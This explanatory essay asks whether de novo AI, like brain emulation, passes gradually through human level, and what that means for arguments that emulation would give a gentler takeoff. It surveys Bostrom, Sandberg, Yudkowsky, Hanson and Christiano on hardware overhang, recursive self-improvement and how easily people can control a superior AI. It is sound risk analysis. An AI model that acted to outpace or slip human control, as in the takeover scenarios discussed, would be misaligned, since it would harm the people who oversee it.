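# Whether AI built from scratch also passes gradually through human level, and what that does to the case for brain emulation

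## The claim that brain emulations would give a gentler takeoff

A whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular brain's function by copying its structure and simulating its parts. The main alternative route to machines with human ability or more is AI built from scratch (de novo AI), which engineers design and train without copying a particular brain. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the present example. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued that it would be safer to build emulations first, partly because a working copy of a human brain would start at about human level, whereas AI built from scratch might leap from well below that level to far above it and leave people little time to react.

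### Copying a brain and training a model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the two routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes emulation as a three-step process, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists the steps as scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning means recording a brain's physical structure in enough detail to copy it. Present methods only work on dead brains. In the usual procedure, described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

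A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron drives another or when a given neuron will fire. The translation step adds this by modelling how the neurons compute. The simplest models treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while detailed ones calculate the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Researchers tune these models against recordings from living brains, because nobody yet knows how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure alone. In the last step, simulation, a computer runs all the models together and connects them to a virtual or robotic body, which provides sensations and carries out movements. Researchers can then check whether the copy's activity and behaviour match the original's.

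De novo AI is built from scratch rather than copied from a brain. To make a language model, for example, engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next word fragment across an enormous body of text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a program can check, to make it a usable assistant.

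A language model can imitate a particular person without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because it would contain a copy of the machinery that stored the person's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

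A faithful brain emulation should start out performing about as well as the person whose brain it copies. An AI built from scratch need not start at that level, and its makers learn what it can do by testing it after training. Even an emulation might not match the person, since *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* allows for poorer copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects.

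### Takeoff and related terms

Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far above it. If the first human-level system ran in 2030 and a vastly superior one in 2032, takeoff would have lasted two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes how Bostrom classifies takeoffs by their length: minutes to days is fast, months to years is moderate, and decades to centuries is slow. It contrasts this with the definition of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A two-year takeoff, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale, could still be slow by Christiano's definition. The two measures can also differ because abilities might grow quickly inside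 a laboratory before any product reaches the market. From here on, this report uses "takeoff" in Bostrom's sense.

Hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when a new kind of mind first works, so whoever owns the hardware can immediately run the mind faster or in many copies. If the first human-level program needed a thousandth of a company's computers, the company could run a thousand copies the same day. A discontinuity is a single step in a trend that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. If machines have been getting 10 per cent faster each year, a new one ten times as fast as the last delivers about 24 years of progress at once.

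The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human expert. In chess it runs from someone who has just learned the moves to the world champion. The crossing time is how long the best AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

A machine can be better than every human at one task and worse than every human at another, which gives it an uneven ability profile. A pocket calculator is an extreme case, since it beats any mathematician at arithmetic but can do little else. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in an attempt to put many tasks on a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks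 that take a skilled person an hour.

### Three claimed benefits of emulation

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons why emulations might be safer than AI built from scratch. *Superintelligence 27*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises them and his doubts about each. The first is that people understand the performance of human-like minds better than that of an unfamiliar design, though they would know less about modified emulations. The second is that emulations would inherit human values, though human nature is an uncertain template, and a copy good enough for paid work might still be too crude to preserve those values. The third is that takeoff might be slower, either because there would be less hardware overhang or because emulations would be faster and more numerous than people without being much better thinkers.

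Some neuroscientists still share the hope behind the first two benefits. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, call humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope with unfamiliar situations, can cooperate, and are the only agents known to have general intelligence. They add that a naive copy of the brain would also reproduce its faults, so they favour copying selected features. These arguments are about what sort of mind an emulation would be, whereas the third benefit, the only one discussed below, is about speed.

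Even with these three benefits, Bostrom found emulation's overall effect on risk unclear. He thought it would probably lower the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but that a second transition, from emulations to AI built from scratch, might come later.

### Four places where progress can be gradual or sudden

"Gradual" can describe progress below human level (the approach), within the human range (the crossing), or above it (the climb). It can also describe the effects outside the laboratory, in work, science, politics and war (the impact).

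| Place | Emulation | De novo AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Emulations of worms, flies and mice, then partial or faulty copies of human brains | Systems that fail at most human tasks, then manage some of them at a beginner's level |
| Crossing | Little or none for a faithful copy, which starts at the donor's level | Rise from beginner to expert, at different dates for different tasks |
| Climb | The same minds at higher speed and in more copies, later with modifications | More capable models, perhaps with AI doing much of the research |
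| Impact | Copies of skilled people enter the labour market | Products spread through firms and households, beginning well before human level |

Progress can be smooth in one of these places and abrupt in another. Sarma and colleagues describe a case where progress is rapid inside AI laboratories but its impact is slow, because firms, regulators and factories take years to adapt. AI can also spread quickly without quickly changing the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet a study of the Danish labour market that Sarma and colleagues cite found minimal macroeconomic effects through early 2024. These figures are old by the standards of the field.

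Takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, is mainly the climb beyond human level, while the fact that an emulation starts at human level bears on the crossing. It takes a further argument to conclude from that starting point that the climb would be gentler, or to conclude that AI will climb slowly because it crossed slowly.

### Why gradualness matters for safety

A slow takeoff would be valuable because it would give people time to act. They could notice dangerous behaviour while a system was still weak enough to switch off or retrain. They could test a safety method on machines similar to the next ones and correct it where it failed. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could make several attempts during a takeoff of a decade, but none during a takeoff of a week. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect a gradual takeoff count on each improvement reaching the world and having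 visible effects before the next large one arrives, and on AI that slightly speeds up AI research coming before AI that speeds it up dramatically.

Bostrom's worries about hardware overhang follow the same reasoning. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he expects a large overhang to leave less opportunity to respond during the transition and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach. It would also help small projects compete, and he thinks they are less likely to be careful. Discussing the second transition, he adds that people or emulations can probably control an AI more easily when its abilities are close to their own. Small steps keep that gap small, provided the controllers improve too.

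A slower takeoff also has the drawback of giving rivals time to catch up. Several powers may then end up with advanced machine intelligence, an outcome Bostrom regards as worse than it may first appear. And a gradual takeoff helps only if someone can see it happening and is in a position to respond. If a laboratory's systems improved smoothly but in secret for a year, the public would still experience the change as a jump.

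### Where the two technologies stand

Language models are in wide use, and developers release more capable ones every few months. Emulation is at a much earlier stage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the organ, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Even in tiny animals, nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once.

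The boldest recent claim of brain emulation is for a fruit fly. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and drank. A human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons. An Eon co-founder presented the result as the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The underlying brain model appeared in *Nature* in 2024, but the claim for the embodied version rests on a video and a post by the company. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Eon senior scientist Philip Shiu, found no brain model that scored highly on all their criteria for even a minimal emulation. Those criteria are demanding, and include connections that grow and disappear with experience and a full system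 of chemical signals.

Some projects whose names suggest brain emulation aim instead to train AI models on brain data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which its scientists hope to collect over five years. One of its instruments, functional MRI, tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a trained model of brain activity, not a neuron-by-neuron copy. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a review in which Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement, more than computing power, now limits how faithful any digital brain can be.

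Estimates of when a human brain emulation might run are imprecise. A researcher writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* considered the idea absurd a few years earlier, but now thinks it likely within a few decades. The researcher took up the subject hoping that emulation would reduce the dangers of AI, but has become less sure of that because AI is advancing so quickly.

In 2014 Bostrom compared brain emulation with AI built from scratch, when neither existed. AI built from scratch now exists, at least in an early form, and anyone can check its development so far against the old expectation that it would leap past human level. If it also passes through human level gradually, it is unclear how much of the contrast with emulation remains.

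## Whether the claim needs AI to jump past human level

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it is "not clear why whole brain emulation should result in a slower takeoff" than AI would, and he puts "perhaps" before each of his two reasons to expect one, a smaller hardware overhang and an advantage only in speed and numbers. He also expected people to see emulation coming. Another argument for a slower takeoff is that an emulation would start at human level, while AI might skip it.

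Only the argument about the starting point depends on AI jumping past human level. The other three would hold if AI improved faster or further than emulations, or arrived with less warning, all of which could happen even if AI passed gradually through human level.

Bostrom's definition of takeoff leaves out most of the crossing. His clock starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has modern information and tools, and stops when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. The difficulty of building the first such machine determines when takeoff begins, while the difficulty of improving it from there determines how long takeoff lasts. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

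rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Emulation would therefore give a slower takeoff if emulations were harder to improve than AI from human level upwards, or if less effort went into improving them. The formula doesn't include how AI reached human level.

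### Less spare hardware

An emulation has to calculate biological detail that an engineer designing a mind from scratch could leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has enough computing power to run 1,000 human-level AIs. If an emulation needs 500 times as much as one of those AIs, the company can run only two emulations. In a 2011 mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg similarly expected emulations to be messy and expensive to run, which would limit how explosively they could take off.

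The claim assumes that running a human-level AI would take only a small share of the hardware available at the time. It doesn't assume a jump past human level, because an AI that took thirty years to get from beginner to expert could still need little hardware per copy at the end. Gradual progress might shrink the overhang of spare hardware if developers had bought more computers at every step and had few left to add. It might also leave a large overhang, since the computers used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

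The assumption about emulation is less secure. Even for an inefficient mind, there will be a large overhang if computers have become very cheap by the time anyone can build it. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures in which emulation has to wait for computing power, for scanning, and for enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run on the day the last requirement arrived. When computing power came last, the number was at most one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it could be far higher. Half of all scenarios gave fewer than a thousand, but the upper part of the distribution reached several billion. Computing power came last in 56 per cent of the futures, but in only 32 per cent when he used an older set of data on computing costs. Sandberg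 warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

Some evidence suggests that computing power won't be the last piece of brain emulation to arrive. Mineault and colleagues report that researchers have already simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, using very simple model neurons, and they regard missing data as the main bottleneck. If such simple neurons are good enough, the first emulation could arrive with a large overhang of computing power, but if it needs detailed ones, computing power becomes an obstacle again. Mineault and colleagues estimate that detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons take about 500 hours on one processor core to simulate one second of activity. At that rate, simulating a second of a whole human brain would take roughly a billion core-hours.

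### Copies instead of better minds

Bostrom's other reason is that an AI might absorb all available computing power into one giant intellect, while extra hardware would give a group of emulations only more members or faster ones. Sandberg adds in his post that making an emulation more intelligent would be slow. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expects the brain's messy design to hold back improvement.

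For this to favour emulation, AI must be easier to improve beyond human level than emulations are, or have a higher ceiling. Again, it needn't jump past human level, since an AI that had passed through the human range gradually could keep improving beyond the point where emulations stalled.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom gives reasons to think emulations might not stall so soon. Building the first one might take hundreds of scanning machines, but improving it would mainly be a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to parts of the cortex, look for simpler models of each neuron, or scan people with other talents. He expects improvement to become much easier once the first emulation works, and perhaps harder again after people have found the easy gains.

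More copies and higher speeds could also make takeoff quick. When Sandberg called the upgrading of emulations slow, he meant slow for a society of emulations, which might live much faster than people do. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as humans. At that speed, they could do a century of research in about five weeks. Bostrom measures the end of takeoff against humanity's combined intellect, so a large enough population of fast emulations could arguably complete a takeoff even if none were cleverer than its donor.

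### Advance warning

Bostrom thought emulation more likely than AI to give notice of its arrival, because it would require many laborious steps, whereas somebody might reach AI through an unexpected conceptual breakthrough. He treats warning as separate from the speed of the takeoff, and he seems right to, because a society could have twenty years' notice of a takeoff that then lasted a week. People could still use those years to prepare.

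In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen years away. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he said it would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. A working emulation of an insect would give a decent idea of how much work remained, and one of a mouse would give a better idea. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that scanning resolution and simulation speed are clearer measures of progress than AI's ambiguous benchmarks.

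At present costs, a project to emulate a human brain would be too big to hide. Mineault and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 of the fastest existing electron microscopes. They extrapolate a cost of $20 trillion to $59 trillion for the wiring diagram alone. But they also think newer methods, some based on cheaper optical microscopes, could produce one for under $1 billion in less than ten years. A company or a government could keep a project of that size fairly quiet, so outsiders would get less warning from the spending as emulation became cheaper.

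The argument also depends on AI's arrival being harder to foresee, but that doesn't require a jump past human level either. An unexpected insight might only take AI from useless to mediocre. AI can also need large investments, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that large, well-funded laboratories tend to be more visible to regulators and researchers. If advanced AI needs such laboratories and improves over many public releases, its development gives warning. Emulation might give little warning. Sandberg thought that if neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could follow a long period in which outsiders saw no progress.

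### A start at human level

One of Eth's arguments for emulation does need AI to jump past human level. He thinks the first emulation is unlikely to take over immediately, because the world already has seven billion beings of human intelligence and none has taken over. But he says the first AI built from scratch "might be vastly more capable than the smartest humans".

If AI instead passes through human level in small steps, the first one to match a person won't be much more capable than one, so Eth's remark about the seven billion will apply to it too. Bostrom says AI could skip the human range if programmers lacked one key insight for a long time and then found it, but he presents this as one of several possibilities.

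Even if AI did jump, starting at human level wouldn't by itself make emulation's takeoff slow. Emulations would also have to be hard to improve or multiply from there, which depends on the arguments about hardware and quality. Sandberg wrote in 2011 that if AI cannot take off explosively, its case essentially "blends into" the emulation scenario, and he personally thought a softer takeoff much more likely. However, he meant by an explosive takeoff self-improvement too fast for society to adapt to, and an AI could take ten years to cross the human range and still improve that fast afterwards.

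In *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, questions the conclusion that an emulation transition would be slower than an AI transition. She says this is unclear and that emulation has its own unusual reason to progress abruptly.

### Gradual progress can be fast

Progress is gradual if it comes in small steps, and slow if those steps take a long time. At a steady rate, the time to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress. Imagine a scale on which a beginner scores 0, the best expert scores 100, and 300 counts as far above human level. An AI that gains 50 points a year crosses the human range in 100 ÷ 50 = 2 years, while one that gains 10 points a year takes 10 years. The table compares these two cases with a jump and with an emulation, assuming four AI releases a year. All the numbers are invented.

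| Invented case | Gain per release | Crossing time | Time from 100 to 300 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jumps from −20 to 300 | 320 points, once | None | None |
| AI gains 50 points a year | 12.5 points | 2 years | 4 years |
| AI gains 10 points a year | 2.5 points | 10 years | 20 years |
| Emulation of a person who scores 90 | None | None | Never reaches 300 in quality |

The emulation is clearly gentler than the jump, at least in the quality of its thinking. At first it is more sudden than the two-year crossing, because it scores 90 on its first day and the AI takes 1.8 years to reach 90. The AI then overtakes it and keeps improving, while the emulation's owners can only run more copies or run them faster. The slower AI takes nine years to reach 90 and another 21 to reach 300. In both gradual cases, any advantage of emulation comes after the AI has caught up with it.

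The last column is correct only if the rate of progress stays constant. Suppose the slower AI took over AI research once it reached 100, and progress became fifty times as fast. It would reach 300 in under five months. If a new version came out every week, each would still gain less than 10 points over the last, so progress would be both gradual and very fast. Progress could also be abrupt at first and slow afterward. An AI that jumped from −20 to 110 in one release and then gained 5 points a year would need 38 years to reach 300.

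In Bostrom's own model of an intelligence explosion, the machine passes through every level of ability without a jump. Let *I* be the machine's intelligence and *c* the constant effort that people put into improving it. He assumes that recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, equals 1/*I*. While people do all the work, intelligence grows at the rate *c* × *I*, which he sets to double it every 18 months. At the crossover point the machine starts to contribute as much effort as they do, and the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the machine is a thousand times as capable.

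Smooth progress may even tend to be quicker. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in a smooth takeoff AI helps to produce better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to AI development until near the end.

The length of the climb also affects how many projects take part. In the invented example, a rival six months behind trails the faster AI by 25 points and the slower one by 5, so it can still compete. If AI jumps past human level instead, a rival six months behind can no longer compete once the jump happens. This is why Bostrom worried that a slower takeoff would make several competing powers more likely. Sandberg, by contrast, counted the spread of power among emulations as an advantage, because laws and markets can restrain many human-like agents but not a single dominant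 AI. The same disagreement would arise over a slow AI takeoff.

### The second transition

Bostrom expects mature AI built from scratch to be more powerful than emulation, so developing it would still be dangerous after emulations arrived. If AI came first, it would make emulation obsolete except as a way of preserving individual minds. Building emulations first would therefore mean going through two dangerous transitions, when building AI first might mean only one.

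Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries an 8 per cent risk, and if the world survives that, the later move to AI carries a 14 per cent risk. The total risk for emulation first is 8 per cent plus 14 per cent of the remaining 92, or about 21 per cent. Emulation first is therefore slightly riskier, even though each of its two transitions is safer than going straight to AI.

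The later move from emulations to AI may be safer than a direct one for two reasons. Emulations would be closer than people to the new AI in speed and number, although Bostrom gives this little weight because the gap could still be wide. The leading emulation project could also use its head start to work out how to make AI safe. With a six-month lead and emulations running 100,000 times as fast as people, it would have 50,000 years of thinking time. But a transition that produced minds this fast would be hard to call slow.

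Eth sees most of emulation's value in preparing for the shift from emulations to AI, which he regards as a much bigger risk than the arrival of emulations. He would like copies of intelligent and ethical people to do this work, but concedes that market forces might select for profitable workers instead, and that tight competition could lead firms to neglect safeguards.

If gradual progress makes AI safer, it weakens the case for building emulations first, because emulation helps by reducing the risk from AI and there is less of that risk to reduce. Suppose gradual progress cuts both AI risks by two-fifths, to 12 per cent for going straight to AI and 8.4 per cent for AI after emulation. Emulation itself still carries an 8 per cent risk, so the total risk of building emulations first is about 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for going straight to AI. But if AI crosses the human range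 gradually and then improves too fast for anyone to respond, its risk may not fall at all, and the earlier figures would still apply.

Gradual progress also makes it less clear which technology comes first. Bostrom's comparison assumes that one arrives before the other, and Eth points out that Hanson's picture of an emulation economy likewise assumes emulation long before AI. If AI already outperforms people at some tasks and is improving at others when the first human emulation runs, the transition to AI has already begun. Emulations might still help make later AI systems safer. But the six-month lead in Bostrom's example is over other emulation projects, and it would give much less time if AI were already close to human level.

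## Why AI was expected to jump past human level, and the replies

Others besides Eth thought that the first human-level AI might far exceed any human. Much of the case for a jump comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who debated it in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from obscurity to overwhelming power very quickly. Hanson expected many projects to advance together while the whole economy sped up. He also expected emulations to come before other advanced AI, and his position has looked less relevant as machine learning has advanced faster than emulation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate with his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky answered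 the essay section by section in an online chat. The transcript, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes much of the essay.

Advocates of a jump have relied on four main arguments. Some of these arguments support the view that AI would cross the human range quickly, and others that it would improve quickly once past it.

### The human range is narrow

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to humans. He complained that people instead picture a scale with the idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The two have the same kind of brain, and the differences between them are tiny compared with what separates either from a chimpanzee. If AI moves along the mouse-to-human scale at a steady pace, and nothing slows it in the human range, it will spend very little time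 there. Bostrom compares AI to a train that passes through the human station without slowing down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distance from idiot to Einstein is a hundredth of the distance from mouse to idiot. An AI that improved at a steady pace and took 30 years to get from mouse to idiot would then cross the human range in under four months. This would still shock anyone who had ignored the AI while it was less intelligent than the idiot.

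Katja Grace criticised this argument when her reading group reached chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*. She said it explains why people might overlook progress in machines that still seem stupid, but gives no reason to think those machines would be easy to improve. Even if the argument is right, it supports only a quick passage through human level, like a train passing a station at constant speed, rather than a jump past it.

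It is also unclear whether the human range is narrow for AI. An average person and the mathematician John von Neumann had brains of about the same size, but von Neumann was vastly better at inventing things. The gap between them for AI depends on how much more computing power, data and research it takes to get from one level to the other, and comparing brains doesn't reveal that. How long AI takes to cross the range is better evidence. If the best AI took decades to go from beginner to expert at many tasks, despite steady work on them, that would count against the argument.

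### Small changes turned apes into humans

Yudkowsky (2013) argues from evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and more ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. If brains became exponentially harder to improve as they got better, he would expect each step to take far longer than the last. He admits the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified".

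In 2021 Yudkowsky made a similar point about chimpanzees. They have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, he said, but nowhere near 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the environment. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people. The same brains later proved capable of nuclear engineering. He concludes that a small change to a design can greatly increase general ability, and that AI developers might come across one, as evolution did. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the dispute, calls the missing ingredient the "secret sauce" of intelligence.

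Christiano replies that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for being useful. They are bad at science because doing science would not have helped them leave more offspring, so their failure doesn't show how hard it is to build something between a chimpanzee and a human. Evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful. If general ability helps with that, they will try to add it as early as possible, even if that makes the system slow or expensive. The first general systems would then be weaker than people and improve from there.

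Yudkowsky thinks this last point is quite plausible. He also accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability, and he described GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as broad but shallow. But he says Christiano has shown only that the evolutionary case might not carry over to AI, then assumes smooth progress without giving evidence. A weak general system might become a very strong one soon after its developers gave it a hundred times as much computing power. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which also criticises Christiano's reply, calls the arguments on this question speculative and moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

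Christiano seems to have the better of this exchange, though not by much. Evolution provides only one example, and it wasn't selecting for technological ability. The example does show that a small change can produce a large gain, which Christiano doesn't deny. Yudkowsky's argument would be weaker if AI systems became useful across many fields while still well below human level and then improved in small steps. A minor design change that suddenly let a system do work developers had tried hard and failed to get from its predecessor would weaken Christiano's reply.

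### One missing piece

A machine may need several parts before it works at all. An aircraft with excellent wings is useless without a means of steering. If general intelligence is like this, and the last missing part is an idea rather than years of further work, everything else could already be in place when someone has the idea. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes the result as AI going from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between.

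Bostrom describes a variant in which an AI has two problem-solving systems, one using specialised techniques and the other general reasoning, and relies on whichever is better. Suppose the specialised system scores 50 and gains 2 points a year, while the general one scores 0 and gains 20. For almost three years the AI appears to improve by 2 points a year. The general system then overtakes at a score of about 56, and the AI's progress becomes ten times as fast without warning, although its score never jumps. Grace makes a similar criticism here, that the example shows how an AI that is easy to improve could look hard to improve, but not why it would be easy to improve.

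Hanson replied in 2008 that there is unlikely to be one missing piece. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of many separate skills, methods and facts, and that people improve machines by adding these little by little. No single innovation would then matter much, and a project that had one could trade it with others, or it could leak to them. Grace allows that a final insight could complete an AI, but says this seems to happen rarely in large projects. She adds that the argument could apply to almost any technology, because it has no special connection with intelligence.

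Christiano asked for examples of the pattern. Yudkowsky offered humans and chimpanzees again, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, and two DeepMind systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both sides can use AlphaGo as evidence. Yudkowsky says that it added little to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance. So a modest technical advance can produce a sharp rise in ability, at least in one game. But AlphaGo played only Go and was built from techniques that other researchers already had, and Hanson's claim is about ability across many fields.

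The historical record can show how often technologies have jumped. For AI itself, the missing-piece argument would be wrong if systems reached expert level in most fields through a long series of modest improvements. Hanson's view would be wrong if one laboratory found a single idea that improved its AI at almost everything, and rivals with similar computers and data could not keep up without it.

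### Machines that improve machines

The oldest of the four arguments is that AI might start to improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

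In Bostrom's account, the rate of AI progress is optimisation power (the effort applied) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improvement). A jump might begin near human level because a machine that does AI research as well as people do can add its effort to theirs, and each improvement to the machine adds more. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as effort.

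Yudkowsky explains the idea with a nuclear reactor, though he says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. In a reactor each neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, one unit leads to a limited total:

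1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

That total is 2 units when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in *k* can therefore change the total enormously, even if *k* rises smoothly.

Yudkowsky sets out three cases. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement dies out, perhaps because each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, no single AI contributes much compared with an economy of billions of people. If *k* is well above 1, and the AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories, its intelligence grows explosively. Yudkowsky thinks this case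 plausible because people have never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or acquire more hardware.

Christiano responds that a machine that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre machine will have sped up research before the great one arrives, so the change will be spread out over time. Yudkowsky objects that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. He points out that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by evolutionary standards.

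The reactor also shows that crossing the threshold doesn't determine how fast growth is afterwards. When Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. He shut it down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. Growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. For AI, the equivalent delays are the time it takes to run experiments, train new models and build chips. If those delays are long, Christiano could be right that takeoff would last years even if he is wrong about the threshold.

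Grace agreed with Bostrom that more people would work on AI as it became exciting, but thought it very ambitious to claim that one project would also grow to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needed. She also questioned the easy gains he expected to be available at human level. Bostrom imagined a human-level AI quickly learning a great deal by reading the internet, and Grace asked why it would not have read most of it already, while it was less intelligent and still learning to read. Language models have so far supported her point, since developers train them on huge quantities of text long before they match people at most tasks. She similarly argued that if more hardware were cheap and helpful, developers would probably be using a lot of it already.

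If AI did most AI research but the pace of improvement barely rose, that would be strong evidence against the self-improvement argument, because recalcitrance would have risen about as fast as effort. A sudden acceleration would be evidence against Christiano's view if there had been no earlier period when AI sped up research moderately.

### Whether weaker versions would already matter

Christiano's separate replies rest on a general argument. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. So the slightly worse version will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds the very powerful one. Investors' incentives are one reason to expect this. If a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody should have been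 willing to spend half as much on one that could merely transform it, and profit from it in the meantime.

This reasoning underlies Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output must double over four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also records his prediction that output will double over eight years before it first doubles over two. Output growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even in Christiano's slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

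A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the test to AI that can do the same work as people. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only about 1, so the total had already almost doubled, from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow. Now suppose AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, and over the previous four years the total has risen only from 100 to 112.5. That takeoff would count as fast, although AI output grew at a steady rate in both cases. The commenter once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, at 30 per cent,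 and later raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent.

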